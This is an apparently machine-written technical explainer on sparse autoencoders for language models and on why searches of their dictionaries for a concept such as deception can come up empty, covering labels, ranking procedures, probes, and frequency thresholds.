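# Failed searches for a concept in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

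## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does it mean to search one for a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. The SAE learns a long list of directions, called its dictionary, and represents each snapshot of the larger network's activity as a combination of a few entries. Many entries have a recognisable meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes one entry for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in pictures, and others that respond to security flaws in code or to deception.

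Someone who wants to know whether a model represents deception can therefore look through its dictionary for an entry that tracks deception. Sometimes the search finds none. The researcher must decide whether the model lacks the concept, the dictionary has no entry for it, or the search overlooked the entry.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, called the token's activation vector, or activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the residual stream, the main channel between layers, as a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Templeton and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway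 through the model, where they expected abstract content.

A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and one can measure how far that point lies along any direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the properties a model represents correspond to such directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If a layer has a direction for furriness and an input's activation lies far along it, the model represents that input, at that layer, as strongly involving fur.

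The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors with which a network encodes single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives an argument based on how networks work. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums. A unit in the next layer can pick out a property that lies along a direction with one weighted sum, whereas a property in some curved arrangement would take several layers to extract.

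The linear representation hypothesis is a working assumption, and its strong form is probably false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates the strong form (all features are directions) from the weak one (some are). It lists several counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, but evidence that one property is a direction in one layer of one model doesn't guarantee the same for another property, layer or model.

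### Superposition

A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed a perpendicular direction, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could represent only 4,000 features, which seems few for a model that handles many subjects and languages. A space can hold far more directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular, and that number grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up traces of the others. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most tokens, because they then seldom interfere with each other.

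Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. They had a network compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and rebuild them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

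Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case, with two features in a single dimension. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the network store only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. Reading the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ gives the right answer except when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both are read as absent. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this error has probability p², which is tiny for rare features. A purely linear readout does much worse, explaining at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. Whether a feature can be read from an activation thus depends partly on the kind of readout.

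### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Superposition is one explanation for why single neurons make poor units of study. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If the meaningful directions run at odd angles to the neurons, researchers need some way of finding them without knowing in advance what they mean. An SAE attempts this with two equations:

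z = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers. E is the encoder matrix, with M rows and n columns, and b is a list of M biases. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z is a list of M numbers, one for each unit, or latent, of the SAE. M is the width of the dictionary and is normally many times larger than n. D is the decoder matrix, with n rows and M columns, and c is a list of n biases. The output x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Column i of D is the direction of latent i in activation space, and the columns make up the dictionary.

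Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² adds up the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The reconstruction error is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of all latent activations, and λ is a positive number, chosen by the researcher, that sets how heavily this sum is penalized. An SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the columns of D to match, so researchers either fix the columns at length one or weight each latent's penalty by the length of its column.

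The average number of latents active on one token is called L0. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In all three, L0 was below 300 and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on a large sample of text. The loss rewards faithful reconstruction from few latents and has no term for meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that recovering some particular structure from the model is a separate matter.

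### One token through four latents

Suppose a model has two dimensions and its SAE has four latents, whose directions form two opposite pairs like those in the toy network at 80% sparsity. Each row of E equals the matching column of D, every encoder bias is −0.5, and c is zero. The token is a word in a French lease, and its activation is x = (2.0, 0.4).

| Latent | What it responds to | Direction | Before ReLU | Activation |
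|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | (1, 0) | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | legal language | (0, 1) | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | computer code | (−1, 0) | −2.0 − 0.5 = −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | recipes | (0, −1) | −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 | 0 |

Only latent 1 fires, so the reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0). The reconstruction error is (0.5, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. With λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.15, for a loss of 0.56. The activation had a small component along the legal direction, but the legal latent did not fire, so that component became part of the error.

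Researchers commonly enforce sparsity in one of three ways. The L1 penalty, the λ‖z‖₁ in the loss above, grows with the total activity of the latents, so it drives weak latents to zero but also shrinks the strong ones. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents on each token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) applied to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold. Latents below their thresholds are set to zero and the others are left unchanged, and the loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their sum.

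With the encoder biases at zero, TopK with K = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both give the French lease an activation of 2.0 on latent 1 and zero on the others. The reconstruction recovers the French part at full strength but still lacks the legal part. With K = 2, the legal latent fires at 0.4 and the reconstruction is exact. Whether the legal latent fires therefore depends on a number that a researcher picked, even though the activation and the four directions are the same.

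### Latents, features and concepts

A latent is one unit of an SAE. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any latent tracks it. A concept is a property that a person has named and wants to find, such as deception. Much of the literature doesn't keep these terms separate. Templeton and colleagues call their latents "features", and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in effect do the same in *Position*, though they reserve "concept" for a characteristic that someone describes in ordinary language.

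The distinction matters because the three do not always match. Elhage and colleagues mention that AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, might rely on a chemical pattern that chemists do not yet understand, which would be a feature without a concept. Lee and colleagues discuss a mismatch in the other direction, in a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Simple classifiers that used its activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When the classifiers instead predicted whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did represent the board, but it distinguished stones by whose turn it was to move, not by the colors the researchers had first looked for.

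Saying that a model has or lacks a feature also assumes that there is a fact of the matter. That assumption seems reasonable for plain properties like "this text is French" but less so for something like deception. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they take no side.

### Searches and probes

To search a dictionary for a concept, a researcher picks a model, a layer and an SAE trained on that layer, and looks for a latent that activates when the concept is present and not otherwise. The researcher can look for the concept in automated labels, which are short descriptions, written by a language model, of what the texts that strongly activate each latent have in common. The researcher can also run texts with and without the concept through the model and rank the latents by how differently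 they respond to the two groups.

The choice of contrasting texts partly determines what the search is for. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for "is a politician". If all the texts are names of people, some politicians and some not, a unit that responds to politics in general will look as good as one that responds specifically to politicians. If the contrasting texts are random tokens, a unit that responds to any person will also look good.

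A probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict from a model's activations whether a concept is present. A dense probe is a linear classifier on the full activation, so it needs no SAE. It multiplies each of the n numbers in x by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. A k-sparse probe may use only k latents of a dictionary. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built both kinds for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. To choose the k latents, they computed each latent's mean activation over the positive examples and over the negative ones, and kept the latents with the largest absolute differences, usually 16 or 128. Gao and colleagues used k = 1, fitting a separate probe to every latent in the dictionary and recording the best score for each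 of 61 tasks. This is close to a direct test of whether any single latent tracks the concept.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so it does not give the probe's sensitivity, which is the share of positives that score above a chosen cut-off. A probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss most positives if the cut-off is strict.

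### Five claims

When a search fails, people can take the failure to support any of five claims, each going further than the one before it.

1. **This search returned nothing.** The claim covers one set of labels or example texts, one dictionary, and one standard for what would have counted as a match.
2. **No latent in the dictionary tracks the concept.** This extends to every latent, including any that the search ranked too low to inspect or that carry a misleading label.
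3. **This layer's activations do not carry the concept.** The subject has changed from z to x, so the claim also covers whatever the SAE left in its reconstruction error. It rules out every way of reading the concept from the layer, linear or otherwise.
4. **The model does not represent the concept.** This takes in all the other layers and every token position.
5. **The model cannot behave in the way the concept describes.** This is a claim about conduct. Templeton and colleagues, writing about latents they did find, warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

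Shi and colleagues grade positive findings on a six-level scale. The lowest level claims only that some decoder reads the feature from the activation better than a guess made without the activation. This is the easiest claim to establish because one working decoder is enough. It is also among the hardest to refute, since a researcher would have to rule out every decoder. Failures therefore can't be graded by simply reversing the scale.

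If the model does not represent a concept, then this layer does not carry it, no latent tracks it, and a sound search will return nothing. But an empty search does not imply any of the other three claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues name several other explanations for an empty search, including the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data and the encoder.

Each stronger claim therefore needs its own argument. Getting from the first claim to the second requires evidence about how often such a search finds latents that do exist, and getting from there to the third requires evidence about what the dictionary omits. The fourth claim requires examining the rest of the model, and the fifth requires an explanation of how a model's behaviour depends on what it represents.

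## How can a search miss a concept that the dictionary contains?

A dictionary may hold a million latents, but a researcher searching it usually reads only a short list, perhaps twenty, chosen by some procedure. The search misses an existing latent if the procedure leaves it off the list, or if the researcher passes over it because its label is wrong. There are six main procedures, and each fails in its own ways.

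### Keyword search over automated labels

In the quickest kind of search, a researcher looks up "deception", "lying" and some synonyms in a list of automated labels, then reads the texts that activate each matching latent. This doesn't require running the model, and it can take minutes because Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts labels for the dictionaries of many open models.

A language model writes each latent's label from passages that strongly activate the latent, so the label can only be as good as those passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 200 randomly chosen labels from a dictionary of about 262,000 latents for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of the latents, the top passages had no coherent pattern for a label to capture. Of the other 45 labels, 23 were accurate and 22 were not. A latent that tracks a concept ought to be among those 45, so a keyword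 search would be relying on a wrong label for about half of such latents. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 65%.

Another way to check a label is to have a language model write new texts that fit it and see whether the latent fires on them. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for dictionaries at six layers, two in each of three models. Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 16 and 38 out of 100. Labels written by the stronger models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did better, but none scored above 56. One latent with a label about web development did not fire on a text about HTML buttons, but fired strongly on a text about Dart, a programming language. GPT-5 had labelled another latent as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

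Both teams were building tools to replace these labels, so they had a reason to look for faults. He and colleagues' scores could also arise even if the labels are accurate, because a latent that fires on only some of the cases it should can stay at zero on a text that fits its label.

A label often gives the topic of the passages that activate a latent most strongly, even though the latent responds to something narrower. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One latent labelled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket". Another latent's label mentions exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but the latent fires on the word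 "exposure" in any sense, including the photographic one, so a search of the labels for photography would miss it.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels can tell similar latents apart. Layer 18 has five latents with "coffee" in their labels. For each label, they chose ten terms that should fit it especially well, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for the label about cafés. They measured how strongly each latent responded to each set of terms, rescaled the results to make them comparable, and added them up in a table. If the labels were accurate, the highest number in each column would be on the diagonal.

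| Latent's label | Terms for wine and coffee | Terms for coffee in general | Terms for coffee experiences | Terms for cafés | Terms for cultural significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.5 | 4.16 |
| coffee and coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
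| coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

Only the general coffee latent and the café latent have the highest values in their own columns. The latent with "wine" in its label barely responds to the terms for wine and coffee, while three of the other four respond to them much more strongly. Someone looking for a wine latent would choose the wrong one because of its label, test it on names of wines, and could easily conclude that the dictionary has no latent for wine.

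Ronge and colleagues conclude that descriptions are unfit for telling latents apart. Their test covered only fifty terms at one layer, which is weak support for that, and it suited the wine latent especially poorly. They found elsewhere that this latent fires after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even in "drank poison", but not on "coffee" alone, so a list of short terms is unlikely to activate it. Its label is still misleading, but for a different reason than the table suggests.

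A label based on activating texts also leaves out the latent's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a latent that fires on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war, so its role seems to be producing phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A search for "war" among such labels would miss it.

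Two proposed methods label a latent by its effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into a score for every token, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second holds the latent at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, then records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

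Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared ordinary labels with the first kind of output label on 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed their accuracy tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output label was more general. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One latent's ordinary label was about political events and milestones, while its output label was about days, weeks and months, so a search for calendar terms would find it only by its output label. Ordinary labels were generally better at predicting which texts activate a latent and output labels at predicting its effects, so it makes sense to search both. Output labels can miss concepts too, because they can only describe what the model's vocabulary can express.

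Dead latents are missing from the ordinary list of labels because there are no activating texts to base a label on. Some of them are dead only on the sample used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead, in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and built prompts from their output labels and tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream latents and 9% of those trained on the output of the model's MLPs (the blocks of neurons inside each layer). Most of the successes came from an unusual input made up of the marker that opens every text and one other token, so it isn't clear how many of these latents would do anything useful on ordinary text.

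A search can miss the right latent even when its label is accurate, because many latents may share that label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 distinct labels. The most common, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 latents. The experts had added notes to some of these, such as "algebra contexts", but a search for "algebra" that covered only the labels would miss any latent with that note. A search for "plural nouns" would return 101 matches, and someone who opened only the first ten could miss the right one. The labels come from two models and many layers and are mostly about grammar, so the rate of sharing may differ in a single dictionary. McCann expects machine-written labels to be worse but did not measure them.

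### Reading the most active latents on a prompt

In the second procedure, the researcher writes a prompt that contains the concept, runs it through the model and the SAE, sorts the latents by activation and reads the top ones. Templeton and colleagues read the top five in one search on Claude 3 Sonnet.

A token has many properties, and the concept a researcher is looking for may be one of the weaker ones. Suppose the researcher wants to find a deception latent and uses the prompt "He told his sister that he had sold the car, though it was parked behind the house." Sixty latents fire on the last token, with the invented values below. The fourth column shows each activation divided by the highest value that the latent has ever reached. The last column shows the activations on a matched prompt in which he really has sold the car.

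| Rank | What the latent responds to | Activation | Share of its own peak | Activation on the honest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost every token | 42 | 0.70 | 41 |
| 2 | stories in the past tense | 24 | 0.48 | 24 |
| 3 | family members | 19 | 0.50 | 19 |
| 4 | cars | 17 | 0.43 | 18 |
| 5 | reported speech | 15 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 6–11 | houses, pronouns, sales and so on | 14 to 8 | below 0.6 | within 1 of the first prompt |
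| 12 | statements the speaker knows to be false | 7 | 0.88 | 0 |

A search can miss a latent that ranks too low in the results. For example, a researcher looking for a deception latent runs a prompt that involves deception and reads the five most active latents. The dictionary contains a deception latent with an accurate label, and it fires on the prompt, but it ranks twelfth. The top five are latents for tense, family, cars and reported speech, and one that is nearly always active. The deception latent would have ranked first if the researcher had sorted by activation as a fraction of each latent's maximum, or had subtracted the activations on an honest version of the prompt.

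Ronge and colleagues found several latents like the first one in the table that fire on over 90% of tokens, including one with a label about climate change that fires on almost 97%. If such a latent also fires strongly, it takes a place in every top-five list. They also found latents that respond to the marker at the start of a text with activations of 100 or more, several of them far above anything ordinary words produce. A search that ranks latents by their highest activation anywhere in the prompt will put these at the top unless the researcher excludes the marker.

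The choice of token can matter just as much. In Ronge and colleagues' tests, all the coffee latents that respond to "cappuccino" fire only on "app", the middle piece of the word. A researcher who checked only the word's last piece would find none of them.

The latent may also not fire on the prompt at all. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly. They gave these to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the share of the new passages on which it fired. They didn't give the model a label for the latent, because a failure could then have come from either the label or the latent. He and colleagues' scores have this ambiguity. In early trials, adding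 a label to the instructions had also made the new passages less likely to activate the latent.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, but of the 1,347 that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning in every passage that activates it and still fail to activate on most passages with that meaning.

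Human raters checked whether the new passages were similar to the latents' own examples. They rated 79% of the 62 passages that failed to activate their latents as indistinguishable from those examples, compared with 83% of the passages that succeeded, so most of the failures were due to the latents rather than the passages. However, some passages gave the latent too little context because they began with the word that should have activated it. Eight highly interpretable latents scored zero, and this may explain three of them.

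Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those of about a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven types of SAE they tried, and it remained after they adjusted for how often latents fire. One known contributor is absorption, where a general latent doesn't fire because a more specific one has. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had more sensitive latents. Researchers move to wider dictionaries to find more specific concepts, but the latents in them are less reliable on average.

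If a latent has a sensitivity of 0.86 and the researcher tries five independent prompts about its concept, the chance that it fails to fire on all five is about 1 in 19,000. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the chance is about one in three. Such failures are therefore a serious problem for only a small minority of the latents in the study. But the study covered only latents that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired when the passages were shortened. These requirements excluded 51% of latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. A latent for something as uncommon as deception could easily be among those excluded, and it may not be as reliable as the rest. Five prompts by one author also tend to resemble each other, which makes five failures more likely than calculated here.

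### Ranking latents by the difference in mean activation

Subtracting the honest version in the table is a small example of the third procedure. The researcher collects, say, 100 texts with the concept and 100 matched texts without it. They average each latent's activation over each set, subtract one average from the other, and examine the latents with the largest differences. This removes latents that are equally active in both sets, including those that are always on.

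Ranking latents by the difference in their average activation between deceptive and honest texts can bury the right one. Suppose the deception latent fires at 7 on 30 of the 100 deceptive texts and never on the honest ones. Its difference is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. If the deceptive texts happen to contain a little more dialogue, a dialogue latent might average 12 on them and 9 on the honest texts, and its difference of 3 would rank higher. A dozen such accidents would push the deception latent off the first page of results. Averaging over every token can lower its rank further. If it fires on one token in each of those 30 texts and every text is 50 tokens long, its difference drops to 0.042, while the dialogue latent may fire throughout. Taking the highest activation in each text avoids this drop but brings back the problem with the opening marker. Dividing each difference by the latent's usual spread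 helps when latents differ in scale.

A careless control set can also cancel the signal. If some of the "honest" texts contain characters who suspect a lie or talk about one, a deception latent may fire there too, and the subtraction removes part of the difference the researcher was looking for. Gurnee and colleagues' politicians example shows the opposite error, where the controls differ too much from the target texts and the search also picks up latents for related concepts.

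### Fitting a k-sparse probe

A k-sparse probe starts from the same two sets of texts. Kantamneni and colleagues picked their k latents by difference in mean activation, so the classifier can't use a latent that ranks too low on that measure. The probe therefore misses any latent that the previous procedure misses, although a larger k makes this less likely.

Gao and colleagues' one-latent probes avoid the shortlist because they cover the whole dictionary, but AUROC works against latents with low sensitivity. Suppose a latent fires on a share s of the positive texts and on none of the negative ones. When it fires on a positive text, that text beats every negative. When it doesn't, both texts score zero, and a tie counts as half. So its AUROC is

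s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

A deception latent that fires on 30% of deceptive texts and no honest ones has an AUROC of 0.65. A latent for quoted speech that fires, always at the same strength, on 80% of deceptive texts and 40% of honest ones has a higher AUROC. In pairs of one deceptive and one honest text, the deceptive text scores higher 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time and ties another 44%. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. A researcher who checked just the top-scoring latent would conclude that the dictionary has only a mediocre proxy for deception.

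Latents can be ranked by precision, the share of the texts they fire on that contain the concept. This ranking would bring the deception latent to the top, along with latents that fired only once and happened to fire on a deceptive text. A dictionary of a million latents may contain many of these, so the researcher has to set a minimum number of firings, and that minimum can exclude the deception latent again.

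### Ranking latents by their causal effect on the output

Unlike the procedures so far, which look at when a latent fires, a causal search tests how changing a latent affects the model's output. The researcher picks a prompt and an output measurement, such as the probability that the model gives a false answer. They then change one latent at a time, by setting it to zero or holding it at a high value, and rank the latents by how much the measurement changes. Running the model again for every latent takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which can be inaccurate if the effect isn't proportional to the change.

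Setting a latent to zero does nothing if it was already at zero, so this kind of search can't find a latent that is inactive on the chosen prompts. Reading the top five has the same problem with sensitivity. If several latents carry the same information, as the coffee latents may, removing one might also change little because the others still provide that information.

Amplifying a latent can reveal its effect even when it is inactive on the input, but the result depends on how far it is amplified. Ronge and colleagues raised a tennis latent by a small amount while the model completed "My favorite sport is", and the answer changed from baseball to soccer. A search that measured the probability of "tennis" at that strength could have ranked this latent low, even though it has an accurate label and did change the output. Too much amplification can turn the output into gibberish. Ronge and colleagues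 also found that steering worked best in the middle layers, was chaotic in early ones and had little influence in late ones, though they based this on examples, not systematic measurement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried several strengths for each latent, choosing them so that the total change in the model's next-token predictions was the same for all latents. This makes the comparison fairer but takes more computation.

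A search can also miss a latent that tracks the concept but doesn't change the output the researcher measures. For example, a model could represent that a character in a story is lying and use this only much later, or in deciding what tone to take. If the researcher measures only whether the next word is true, this latent shows no effect and ranks at the bottom.

### Comparing latent directions with a probe's direction

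The last procedure starts with a dense probe, whose weights form a direction w in activation space. The researcher computes the cosine similarity between w and each latent's decoder direction d, w·d / (‖w‖‖d‖), and examines the latents with the highest values. The similarity is 1 when w and d point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A search that compares a probe's direction with the dictionary's directions can miss a concept because the best direction for detecting it can be quite different from the direction along which the model represents it. This happens when other features interfere. Suppose a two-dimensional model represents deception along (1, 0) and dialogue along (0.8, 0.6), and the amount of dialogue varies a lot from text to text. A probe along (1, 0) picks up dialogue as well. The best probe ignores dialogue completely, so it has to be perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6),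 which makes it (0.6, −0.8).

The cosine between this probe and the deception latent is 0.6. An unrelated latent with direction (0, −1) has a cosine of 0.8 with the probe, so it ranks higher. In a real model with thousands of dimensions and many interfering features, the probe may differ from the model's own direction in many small ways at once, and the right latent may not stand out.

A researcher can reduce the problem by replacing the probe's weights with the difference between the average activations of the two sets of texts. If dialogue is equally common in both sets, its contribution cancels and the difference points along (1, 0). If it is more common in the deceptive texts, the difference tilts toward dialogue and the dialogue latent moves up the list. A researcher can also compare the probe with the rows of the encoder matrix. These may lie closer to the probe than the decoder's columns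 do, since the encoder, like the probe, has to detect a feature despite interference.

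## Which concepts are too rare or too weak to get a latent?

A better search procedure only helps if the dictionary has a latent for the concept. Often it has none, even though the model represents the concept. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them where they lower the loss most. The concepts left out tend to be rare in the SAE's training text, or to make up only a small part of the activation when they occur.

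### The completeness study

The main evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues, who checked how fully their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of concepts, such as the boroughs of London. For each concept, they wrote a short prompt ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described each latent, and a human rater judged whether any description gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. The description "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count for Feynman, but it would just barely count if it said "especially Richard Feynman".

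"Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents for about 60% of London's boroughs, or roughly 19 out of 32, in its largest dictionary. Yet Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked and could name dozens of streets in many of them. The search may have missed a few latents because it considered only the top five on the last token. But the same procedure found more boroughs in larger dictionaries, so missed latents probably don't explain most of the gap.

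Templeton and colleagues then studied how coverage depends on how common a concept is. They used 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAE's training data. The count is imperfect for words like "lead", which usually doesn't mean the metal. Elements whose names appeared often almost always had a latent, while those whose names appeared rarely or not at all did not.

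In each of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. This threshold was similar across the four categories of concept. They counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
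| 1.0 million | about 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided once the number of alive latents was divided out. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a concept occurring once in N tokens needs a dictionary with about N alive latents.

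A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens probably has no latent in the largest dictionary, which has an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about 100 million alive latents for an even chance of including the rarer concept. If 65% of latents die, its width would have to be 100 million / 0.35, or about 286 million, which is more than eight times the width of the largest dictionary. The required width may be even larger, because the share of dead latents grew with width in all three dictionaries.

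Coverage rises gradually with frequency, so the rule gives the odds that a concept gets a latent, not a sharp cut-off. The outcome also depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their latents.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, which says that the nth most common item occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. If concepts follow this law and a dictionary covers the N most common ones, the rarest concept it covers occurs about 1/N as often as the most common. If the most common concept is present on nearly every token, the threshold for getting a latent is therefore a frequency of about 1/N.

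The study covers only one layer of one model, three dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty, and concepts with one-word names. It also tested only for latents dedicated to a single concept, but a dictionary can represent a concept without one. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

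### How much a latent lowers the loss

The loss function explains why a concept's frequency matters and why other factors matter too. In the simplest case, a concept is present on a fraction p of tokens, where it adds a vector of length a to the activation, in a direction that no other feature or latent uses.

On a token with the concept, a dictionary without a latent for it misses this vector completely, which adds a² to the loss. If the dictionary has a latent in that direction with activation z, the error is (a − z)² and the L1 penalty is λz, so the latent's part of the loss is

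(a − z)² + λz.

This is smallest when z = a − λ/2, so the penalty shrinks the activation by λ/2. Substituting this value gives

λ²/4 + λ(a − λ/2) = λa − λ²/4.

The saving on this token is the difference between the two cases:

a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)².

The concept is present on a share p of tokens, so the latent lowers the average loss by p(a − λ/2)². If a is λ/2 or less, the best activation is zero and the latent does not lower the loss, however common the concept is.

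Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. This puts the cut-off at a strength of 2.5. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but in a model with 4,096 dimensions a typical activation would have a length of about 64, so a concept that contributed less than 4% of that length would get no latent.

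The following table compares three concepts, with invented frequencies and strengths.

| Concept | Occurs once in | Strength a | Saving per occurrence, λ = 5 | Saving per billion tokens, λ = 5 | Saving per billion tokens, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slightly formal tone | 1,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| a regional spelling | 1 million tokens | 5 | 6.25 | 6,250 | 16,000 |
| a nerve agent | 10 million tokens | 12.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 13,225 |

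With λ = 5 and room for only one more latent, the loss is lowest if the latent goes to the nerve agent, which is ten times rarer than the regional spelling but stronger. The formal tone gets no latent, although it is by far the most common. With λ = 2, the order reverses, and a latent for the formal tone lowers the loss the most and one for the nerve agent the least. Which concepts get a latent therefore depends on the researcher's choice of penalty as well as on the model.

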